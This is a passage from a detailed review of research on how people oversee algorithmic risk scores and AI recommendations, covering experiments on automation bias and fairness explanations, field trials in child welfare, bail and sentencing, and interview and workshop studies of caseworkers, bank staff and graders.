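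The software may also have been more accurate in the experiment than it would be for new people, because the team trained it on all 528 applicants and did not test it on a separate group.

Participants also had little at stake. Recruiters received about €6 on average and bankers €4.40, and none had to defend a choice to a manager or a rejected applicant. Real accountability could make people more careful, or it could make them defer to the software to avoid blame.

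### Pretrial scores, résumés and mammograms

*Disparate Interactions* (2019) had already cast doubt on the idea that people correct a score's mistakes. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score did by itself, and they couldn't judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Using the score also led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white ones. A court could therefore find a score fair and still get unfair decisions from the people using it.

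The participants were not judges, and predicting what someone will do is only part of deciding whether to release them. But their failure to improve on the score fits later evidence. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone among the evidence that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the two together may make better decisions than the person would alone, but they tend to make worse ones than the AI would alone.

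In-Mind explains the difficulty with an imaginary hospital where software diagnoses 90 percent of cases correctly and doctors 80 percent. The doctors would have to recognise the cases in which the software is wrong, although they are wrong more often. They could still help if their mistakes differed from the software's. A doctor who knows that a patient recently changed medication may catch an error that the software could not have avoided.

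People do follow biased advice in some settings. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), participants screened résumés with recommendations from simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The results may differ from those of the Commission's experiment partly because the candidates were equally qualified. Even a weak recommendation can decide between two equally good résumés, and a reviewer who accepts it each time may never notice a pattern.

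HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took an implicit association test, designed to detect subconscious bias. The test is inexpensive, but most of the bias remained.

Reviewers with relevant expertise do better, though not always by much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the radiology experiment cited by the EDPS, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

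Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. They therefore changed about one correct suggestion in five to a wrong rating and corrected about one wrong suggestion in five, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly zero. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time with correct suggestions and 45 percent with wrong ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8. These d′ values are approximate because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating.

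Experience mattered, but even the experts missed more than half of the planted errors. Unlike the recruiters, they had trained for the task and had the image in front of them. A supervisor reviewing a risk score usually has less to check it against, since nobody yet knows whether the child will come to harm.

The planted errors also make the experiment unlike ordinary practice. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a system that made so many mistakes. If errors were rarer, radiologists might become less watchful and miss a larger share of them. But they might also take more care with real patients, who could sue.

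### Explanations that change trust but not judgment

There is little evidence that reviewers who lack information decide better when they are shown why the software reached its result. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier experiments on explanations in general. In one, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate. In the other, explanations that gave more than the AI's confidence had no significant effect on trust and could make decisions less accurate.

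Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested fairness directly in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Their participants reviewed a program's guesses about people's occupations, based on short biographies. Such programs can make stereotyped mistakes, such as taking a female professor for a teacher. The explanations highlighted the words that had supposedly influenced each guess.

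When the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and obviously related to gender, participants overrode more of the guesses that matched gender stereotypes. They accepted more mistaken guesses that matched those stereotypes when the words looked relevant to the job. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct guesses from incorrect ones.

Displaying a score's inputs is an unreliable way to expose discrimination. A lender's software could give weight to an applicant's postcode because it is closely linked to ethnicity, and a reviewer might see postcode as a sensible reason and check less carefully. A reviewer who sees "gender" in an explanation may also reject a result that would have been the same without it.

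The Commission's experiment gives another reason for doubt. Its participants saw a separate grade for gender but still treated the generic software much like the fair software. However, they relied on both so little that the explanation could hardly have reduced their reliance further.

### Telling reviewers that a model is biased

Daish and colleagues tried a more explicit approach, showing reviewers on screen how biased the model was and against which ethnic group. They recruited 48 people in the United States, half of them black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole. The profiles came from the Broward County data behind ProPublica's investigation. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes, so that neither race nor sex was linked to reoffending.

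Every participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the model's supposed bias. The order of the three parts varied. The researchers compared each person's accuracy for black and white candidates, ignoring which group did better. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between men and women fell similarly, from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0 points.

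The number of decisions could explain these results. Someone who makes eight decisions judges only four black and four white candidates, so one lucky guess changes the gap by 25 points. An unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time would have an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The gaps in the experiment were no larger than these. Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the varying number of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

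Their other main result is doubtful for a similar reason. The average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45 percent without AI to 63 percent with the charts. But half the candidates in each part had reoffended, and participants were right about 60 percent of the time throughout, so more than half of all denials must have been correct even without AI. The average of 45 percent probably reflects people who denied parole to very few candidates, or to none, in the shortest part.

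The researchers generated the charts from random numbers, so the charts could not have helped anyone identify a wrong recommendation. The recommendations were right exactly half the time. This design simplified the comparison, but the experiment could show only whether a warning changes behaviour, not whether a truthful warning improves decisions. Overall accuracy was the same with and without the charts. Participants agreed with the AI 57 percent of the time with the charts and 59 percent without them, which is not a significant difference. They also found the system harder to use with the charts.

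A better version of the experiment would give every participant the same number of decisions in each part and base the warnings on a model with a known bias. Even then, a warning about a whole model wouldn't show which recommendations were wrong. Wisconsin's written warnings about COMPAS have the same weakness.

### Warning reviewers about one person's treatment

A fairness score from a runtime monitor would address this by pointing to a particular decision. Biewer and colleagues announced user studies of their monitor in 2023, but no well-known published experiment appears to have warned reviewers that the system had treated one individual inconsistently, though a small or recent one may exist. For now, the claim that such warnings help overseers rests on reasoning and on research about related tools.

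One of those tools is FairAware, a dashboard for checking software that suggests job vacancies. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard includes two measures of individual fairness. One is how many of a candidate's closest matches received the same recommendation, and the other is how often the recommendation would change if a sensitive characteristic, such as gender, were different.

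The dashboard presents these as group averages, partly to protect candidates' privacy, so users can't see which person the software treated inconsistently. The researchers asked participants to pick a characteristic and name the group that fared worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the characteristic ("gender") instead of the group ("female"), and the remaining 14 were wrong.

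Participants who spent longer on the task did better, but those who scored higher on a test of how the dashboard worked did not. The median test score was only 43 percent, even after participants had used the dashboard. Those already familiar with fairness measures felt that they understood the dashboard much better, but their test scores were barely higher. An organisation that chose overseers for their confidence with statistics might therefore pick people who misread the dashboard.

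Every participant used the same dashboard, so the study can't show whether the dashboard improved anyone's ability to find bias. It does suggest that people can respond correctly to a warning they don't understand if the screen makes the answer obvious. That would be enough to notice a negative fairness score, but not to decide whether the comparison behind the score was reasonable.

Loan officers seem interested in comparing individuals. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), a design study of a tool for investigating fairness, all the data scientists and six loan officers said they would use a feature that put two applications side by side. One loan officer compared a refused application with an approved one, noticed that the refused applicant had asked for much more money, and thought this was probably one of the main reasons for the refusal.

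That explanation may well have been right. But two real applicants nearly always differ in something, and a reviewer who looks for an innocent reason will usually find one. An invented counterpart who matches the applicant in all but one or two details could make such a reason harder to find. An experiment could measure whether reviewers would then judge more accurately.

An experiment with a fairness monitor would need to include some false warnings, because otherwise a reviewer who followed every warning would get a perfect result. It would also need unfair decisions that the monitor had missed. Researchers could compare reviewers who saw a positive fairness score on those cases with reviewers who saw only the risk score, to find out whether the positive score makes people less likely to check for unfairness themselves.

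## Field studies of judges and child-welfare screeners

A software fault in Allegheny County caused the county's tool to display risk scores for some reports about children that differed from the scores its model should have produced. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors themselves, but the fault let them check whether trained staff followed wrong scores when making real decisions.

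Records of real decisions are better evidence of how overseers behave at work than experiments are. But they are often less useful for judging whether the overseers were right, because a decision can determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared screening decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county had the tool, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. The study excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, because staff had no choice about those. This left 11,802 reports.

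The tool's first version predicted how likely each child was to be removed from home and to be reported to the hotline again, and displayed the highest score. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, staff also saw a "mandatory" flag and needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. Because of a fault in the database queries, they sometimes returned a zero where a family had a record. When the researchers compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later, most were the same or close, but some were far apart.

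Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after they began using it, but the share they investigated among reports that warranted a mandatory flag rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Staff also made up for many scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports that should have scored higher, and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15 percent in the second. If a report qualified for a mandatory flag, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

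Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with a mandatory flag and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, so most of the wrongly flagged families still received a visit. Staff did override mistaken flags more often than correct ones, 43 percent of the time compared with less than 34 percent.

These findings don't show that staff noticed the fault. A screener who read a family's file, saw a long history and decided to investigate would produce the same pattern without suspecting the score. That protects the family being screened, but the fault remains and can affect the next family. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although staff might also have trusted that summary and stopped checking the original records.

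The study also counts a score as "correct" if it is the one the model should have displayed, even if that score was a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. Investigators' decisions to offer services are more independent evidence, but they exist only for families that staff chose to investigate.

### Racial gaps with and without the staff

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used Allegheny's records to ask whether staff made the tool's recommendations more or less equal between black and white children. After they published their results in 2022, the county told them that their data had problems, including an unreliable identifier for individual children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the whole analysis with corrected data on 35,697 children reported between August 2016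 and May 2018. The shares investigated were:

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The middle row assumes that the county would have investigated every child the tool rated as high risk. That is 58 percent of all the children, considerably more than staff investigated, and a higher threshold would have produced a different gap. But the relative difference was also larger for the tool alone. Following its ratings, the county would have investigated black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times when staff used the tool.

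The racial gap in staff decisions hardly changed after staff began using the tool. It was smaller than the gap the hypothetical automatic system would have produced, and in that sense Stapleton and colleagues are right to conclude that staff reduced the tool's racial disparities. It would be more accurate to say that staff did not adopt the tool's larger gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found only slight changes in how often staff investigated black and white children.

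A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. Black children's higher scores could partly reflect closer official scrutiny, as with the arrest records in the COMPAS dispute. But if the higher scores reflected real danger instead, discounting them could have left children unprotected.

The accuracy comparison was also inconclusive. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children, and staff using the tool were correct for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the order reversed, with the tool at 48.4 percent and staff at 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also point out that the tool's predictions can affect the events it predicts, and that staff were not trying to predict those events.

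### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided many of these problems by randomizing which families' scores the Colorado teams could see. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. A computer assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and the assignment stayed the same if someone reported the family again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

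The researchers used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report, to find out whether children fared better. They combined six measures, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time. Hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, although that result is slightly less certain.

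The largest change was among the most seriously affected children. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample fell from 1.5 percent without the score to 0.6 percent with it. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, which makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

Teams with access to the score investigated no more families than teams without it, and no more of the families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children these teams referred to them, compared with 6 percent for teams without the score. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards.

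Based on the teams' notes, Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool's summary of a family's history saved effort that teams could put into the new allegation, which they had just heard and the tool did not use. With the score available, teams were more likely to write about siblings, custody and recent changes. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". The researchers can't rule out that simply being reminded of a family's history helped, regardless of the score.

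The trial also offers some evidence on whether Colorado should have adopted a mandatory rule like Allegheny's. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Requiring teams to investigate these children would therefore have caught many serious cases missed by teams without the score, but few missed by teams with it.

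The trial's evidence against full automation is much weaker than its evidence that people decide better with this score than without it. No group in the trial had its decisions made by the tool alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one, using assumptions that favoured the tool. Teams with the score did slightly better than the simulated tool under realistic assumptions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

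It also found a racial difference in investigations. When scores were hidden, black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. When scores were visible, the rates were comparable. These results need caution because the sample had only 170 black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

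The latest version of the paper, dated February 2026, withdraws two earlier results. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction in health gaps between disadvantaged children and others, but that result depended on a software error. With the error corrected, the estimated reduction is still large but could be due to chance. Another draft found that access to the score made teams slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring children. That finding came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool.

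### Dane County and the conduct nobody sees

Colorado's hospitals recorded injuries whether or not anyone had investigated the family. Courts rarely have such complete information, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, no one can observe how that person would have behaved if released.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same high risk score, and 40 of them would commit a crime if released. A judge releases the 50 who have steady jobs, and 10 of them commit a crime. Someone who studied only the released defendants would put the risk at 20 percent and conclude that the score was too high, although the risk for the whole group is 40 percent. Of the 50 in jail, 20 would not have committed a crime if released, but nobody can tell which 20. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

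A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how a risk assessment affects bail decisions. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a *signature bond*, which requires no payment, or to demand *cash bail*. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner saw the risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The assessment used age and criminal history to produce scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for committing a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turned these into a recommendation. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that, as far as they know, this was the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

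In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used 1,891 interim cases to test whether the recommendations reduced mistakes. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person then missed court or committed a crime.

They could not count the first kind of mistake directly, but random assignment let them measure how the number changed. For example, a judge might see 1,000 defendants without the recommendation and 1,000 with it. Because defendants are assigned at random, each group contains roughly the same unknown number of people, N, who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these people without the recommendation and 580 with it, the judge needlessly demands cash bail from N − 560 people in the first group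 and N − 580 in the second. The judge therefore makes 20 fewer of these mistakes with the recommendation, whatever N is.

This calculation works only if the recommendation affects defendants through the judge's decision alone. If the judge told defendants their scores and that frightened some into turning up to court, the result would be wrong.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes. The trial had no group of cases decided by the formula alone, so they could calculate only a range of possible error rates for such decisions. The ranges indicated that always following the formula would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions.

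Which system is better also depends on how bad one considers each kind of mistake. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge over the formula if one considers needless bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. The data did not clearly favour the formula at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

These figures cover only about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and Grimon and Mills note that the earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues evaluated a single judge. Another judge might have used the same recommendations much better or worse.

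*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the full trial, also found that the assessment changed decisions but not outcomes. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the assessment, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Across the whole trial, 28 percent of people whose commissioner saw the assessment committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 percent of the others. There was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either.

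Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, since people with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect, because they estimate that it changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of people. If so, even a perfect overseer could hardly have reduced crime by deciding who had to pay bail, and the unchanged crime rate is weak evidence of how well the commissioner used the scores.

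### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Judges elsewhere have also responded to risk scores in ways reformers did not expect. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Kentucky's experience shows that a recommendation attached to a risk score can matter separately from the score. Judges there already had risk predictions when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that the moderate category ended at 13 points, so a defendant with 14 points did not receive the lenient recommendation.

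Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 to compare what changed for defendants on either side of that line. The new policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some had previously ignored, and this could have caused part of the change. Albright estimated that judges had already used the scores in about 80 percent of cases and adjusted for the rest. The recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line.

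The recommendation even changed decisions about people whose low risk was obvious. Among defendants charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, although judges learned nothing new about these people from the recommendation. Albright argues that it made leniency safer for judges, since whoever designed it would share the blame for a bad outcome. The results fit this explanation but don't measure judges' fear of blame.

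*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites a study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones, and that racial disparities in release grew. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the same study found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more. This could widen the racial gap in release across the state even if every judge treated black and white defendants identically. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites two other studies to suggest that overrides more often favour white defendants.

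Pruss also reports that the total number of releases ultimately did not increase. This is compatible with Albright's later findings, because people who would have paid bail go home whether or not it is waived.

Judges in Virginia received risk assessments when sentencing people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Judges had systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggested that they had aims besides preventing crime.

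One of those aims seems to have been leniency towards the young. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) summarises the study's simulation of what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, but many people also think they are less to blame. A judge who overrides a young defendant's high score may therefore agree with the prediction and still think the recommended sentence unjust.

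Judges also came to rely less on Virginia's tool after initially changing their sentencing in response to it. A study covering only the first months after such a tool was introduced could therefore greatly overestimate its lasting effect.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate is easy to calculate from records, but it can be a misleading measure of whether oversight works, because a judge who agrees with a recommendation might have made the same decision without seeing it. In the Dane County trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases where it was visible and departed from it in 24.5 percent. The judge also made the recommended decision in 69.9 percent of cases where the recommendation was hidden, so seeing it increased agreement by only about 6 percentage points.

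A very low override rate is no easier to interpret, because good software with excellent oversight can produce the same rate as bad software with poor oversight. Suppose two job centres use software to decide who gets training, and staff at each change 2 percent of its decisions. At the first, the software makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, and staff find and correct all of them. At the second, it makes 200 mistakes, and staff barely look at the files and change 20 decisions roughly at random. On average, they correct four mistakes and create 16 new ones.

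A high override rate is ambiguous too. Allegheny's staff overrode about a third of mandatory flags, which helped some wrongly flagged families, but most of the flags they overrode could still have been correct. A comparison like the one in Dane County is more informative. To show that it did not "draw strongly" on a credit score, the test from the *SCHUFA* judgment, a lender could have staff assess a random sample of applications with the score hidden.

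Average rates also hide large differences between judges. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac describe "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed their scoring tools.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) measured how well individual bail judges used their power to override algorithmic recommendations. Such studies often rely on cases being assigned to stricter and more lenient judges more or less by chance. What happens after lenient judges release people then provides evidence about similar people detained by stricter judges. This partly solves the selective labels problem without a randomised trial, but it fails if some judges systematically get harder cases.

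In the study, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. Banning overrides would therefore lose some good decisions, but encouraging every judge to override more would probably make decisions worse.

### Why some overseers help and others do harm

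Access to information that the score leaves out probably best explains the successes in child welfare. Allegheny's staff could hear the allegation and look up records that the faulty queries had missed. They had also learned to assess families before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. In Colorado, the developers agreed to leave the current allegation out of the model, which gave teams information to add to the score. A judge who has only a few minutes and sees much the same criminal record that the score summarises has less to add.

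Extra information doesn't help if people use it badly. A judge may notice a defendant's remorse, which could be relevant, but also their race, which should not be. Discretion allowed Allegheny's staff to protect families from wrong scores, but it also allowed Kentucky's judges to withhold leniency from black defendants. Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides might prevent some biased ones, but it would also discourage useful ones.

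Feedback may also matter. Allegheny's staff can learn from an investigator's findings that an investigation was unnecessary. The share of investigated reports that led to no services was 63 percent before the tool was introduced and 56 percent afterwards. A bail judge usually learns only about mistaken releases, because a released defendant who commits a crime may appear in the news, but the judge doesn't find out when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. None of these studies varied the feedback that overseers received, so its effect is still uncertain.

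There is better evidence that judges respond to the threat of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. These judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, then returned to normal within a few weeks. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that the extra compliance made anyone safer.

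## Transcripts, interviews and workshops with decision makers

Records of decisions can show that an official departed from a score, but usually not why. To find out, researchers have recorded caseworkers discussing scores, interviewed bank staff, and asked people to oversee an AI system and describe the experience. These studies are good at revealing people's reasons and the obstacles they face, but they cover few people, who are seldom chosen at random. So they can't show how common a reason is or whether removing an obstacle would improve decisions.

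### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Douglas County, Colorado, ran a randomised trial of a risk score for child-welfare reports, separate from the one Grimon and Mills studied. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed what the county's teams said in their meetings. The county filmed 52 meetings, but only 41 recordings saved properly. These recordings covered 207 reports of suspected maltreatment, a random subset of which went to teams that could see the score. The researchers grouped the caseworkers' remarks into themes drawn from the transcripts, a method called *open coding*. They did this twice, independently, then resolved the disagreements.

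The tool used 460 predictors from child-welfare and public-benefit records to estimate a child's risk of removal from home within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. It did not use the new report. Teams read the family's history and the report, discussed them and formed an initial view before they opened the score. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, but one took 1 minute and another took 40.

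When caseworkers agreed with the score, they acknowledged it and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. This agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the team had just read much of the same child-welfare history that the tool used. If that history was misleading, the team and the score could be wrong for the same reason.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". A team that was unsure about a complex report opened the score, saw an 8, and took it as confirmation that the case was unclear. But children with scores below 9 had an estimated chance of removal within two years of less than 5 percent. The screen displayed these estimates, yet the caseworkers discussed only the score, as in Grimon and Mills's trial. Even using the percentages, they would have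 had to decide what chance of removal justified an investigation.

Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but rarely changed their minds. They often guessed the score before opening it. In one meeting someone guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. They argued that it relied too heavily on a family's past, or gave too much weight to certain risks, such as parents' drinking. They also pointed out that it lacked context, such as whether a parent was already seeing a counsellor.

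Some of these explanations were sound. The tool ignored the new report, so a fresh injury could not raise the score of a child with no history. Others were based on a misunderstanding of the tool. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the only item in the family's history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. All the caseworkers had received three hours of training, though some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

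Even a sound explanation doesn't show that the decision was right. One team closed a report of suspected neglect that had scored 19, and a caseworker noted that the boy had soap and had eventually got home from school. The team may have noticed important information the tool lacked, or it may have been defending a decision it had already made. The study didn't follow the children afterwards, so it can't show which.

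The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards investigating. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 prompted caseworkers to alert colleagues who were already handling an earlier report about the same child.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed minds. But the estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with a ten-point higher score raising the odds of an investigation by more than half. If there really was no association, the teams' judgments about which families needed attention differed widely from the tool's scores, and it is impossible to tell from the transcripts which were right.

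The order of the meeting may explain part of the result. A team that sees the score last can form an independent view, but it can also dismiss the score more easily. The researchers recorded meetings in one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that someone would study the recordings. The researchers found no sign that caseworkers resented the tool or saw it as a threat to their authority.

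### How a bank's traffic light divides responsibility

Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt advisers and representatives of SCHUFA and the financial regulator. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes the results, and their longer German report, *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), adds detail about what bank staff may do. According to HIIG's project page, *human in the loop*, the fieldwork took place in 2024, before SCHUFA introduced its simpler score.

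A bank combines SCHUFA's score with its own data on the applicant's income, spending and account history. Rules set by the bank's management then turn the result into a traffic-light rating. Green is a recommendation to approve the application, red is a recommendation to refuse it, and yellow means it goes to a risk analyst.

Front-desk staff have practically no freedom to depart from a green or red light. They can look up the score, but the system doesn't display it automatically and they rarely check. If the light is yellow, they can add a recommendation, which the analyst may ignore. An application with a red light gets a second review only if staff notice that the case is exceptional or the customer asks for a review. Risk analysts have much more freedom. They can approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating, and they typically make one or two decisions a day.

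Staff can also bypass the automated process when a customer's circumstances don't fit it. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but under the system's rules he had no income. Such discretion can hurt customers too. The same adviser often heard the credit department reject a business because another customer in its industry had once defaulted.

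A credit-risk specialist told the researchers that "people make the decisions". That fairly describes what happens after a yellow light, but after a red one it is hard to say who decided. Managers chose the rules, technical staff programmed them, SCHUFA supplied a score, and the employee who tells the customer had no real say. Züger and colleagues found that no person or institution understood the whole process. Some staff didn't know whether the system they used was AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules.

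Customers also become responsible for part of the process because they enter much of the data. Online forms often have no free-text field, so an applicant with unusual circumstances may have nowhere to explain them. Someone who applies at a branch can at least ask an employee for help.

The yellow light sensibly reserves an expert's time for difficult cases, and Züger and colleagues recommend similar arrangements elsewhere. But it flags uncertainty about repayment, not unfairness. If the rules treat someone unfairly and produce a clear red light, no analyst will see the application unless somebody asks. The bank is also unlikely to discover the mistake later, because of the same selective labels problem that affects bail decisions.

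The researchers suggest appointing someone to oversee the entire process and explain it to everyone involved. This would address the confusion they found, but they did not test it. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary for general readers, goes further and concludes that combining human judgment with automation creates "real added value". The interviews are weak evidence for this, since many of those who praised human expertise were describing their own profession. The researchers did not compare the banks' decisions with those of a fully automated system, which they acknowledge was beyond the scope of their study.

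### Oversight as a job

Even with authority and information, a bank's overseers could have a job that nobody can do well for long. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) explored this problem in four workshops with 12 students and researchers from computer science and psychology, all with experience of grading. Each group of three first oversaw an AI system that graded student tests, then designed a better screen for the task on paper.

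Participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves, which they soon found impossible and frustrating. On reflection, they identified narrower tasks, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking for points it had wrongly awarded, or checking the students it had narrowly failed. Some preferred to focus on the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

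Several participants felt bored, tired or useless. One participant, who had looked for undeserved points, felt bad about lowering students' grades. An overseer who avoided lowering grades for this reason would correct only the errors that harmed students, which would be unfair to students who earned the same grade without an error in their favour.

The participants wanted a clear role, a better understanding of the AI, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. Their designs grouped borderline cases together and showed how confident the AI was in its grades. Two groups left out the option to accept or reject each grade so that overseers would not slip back into grading every test. One group also wanted to limit direct corrections. Article 14 of the AI Act would restrict this for high-risk systems, because it requires that overseers be able to reverse individual outputs.

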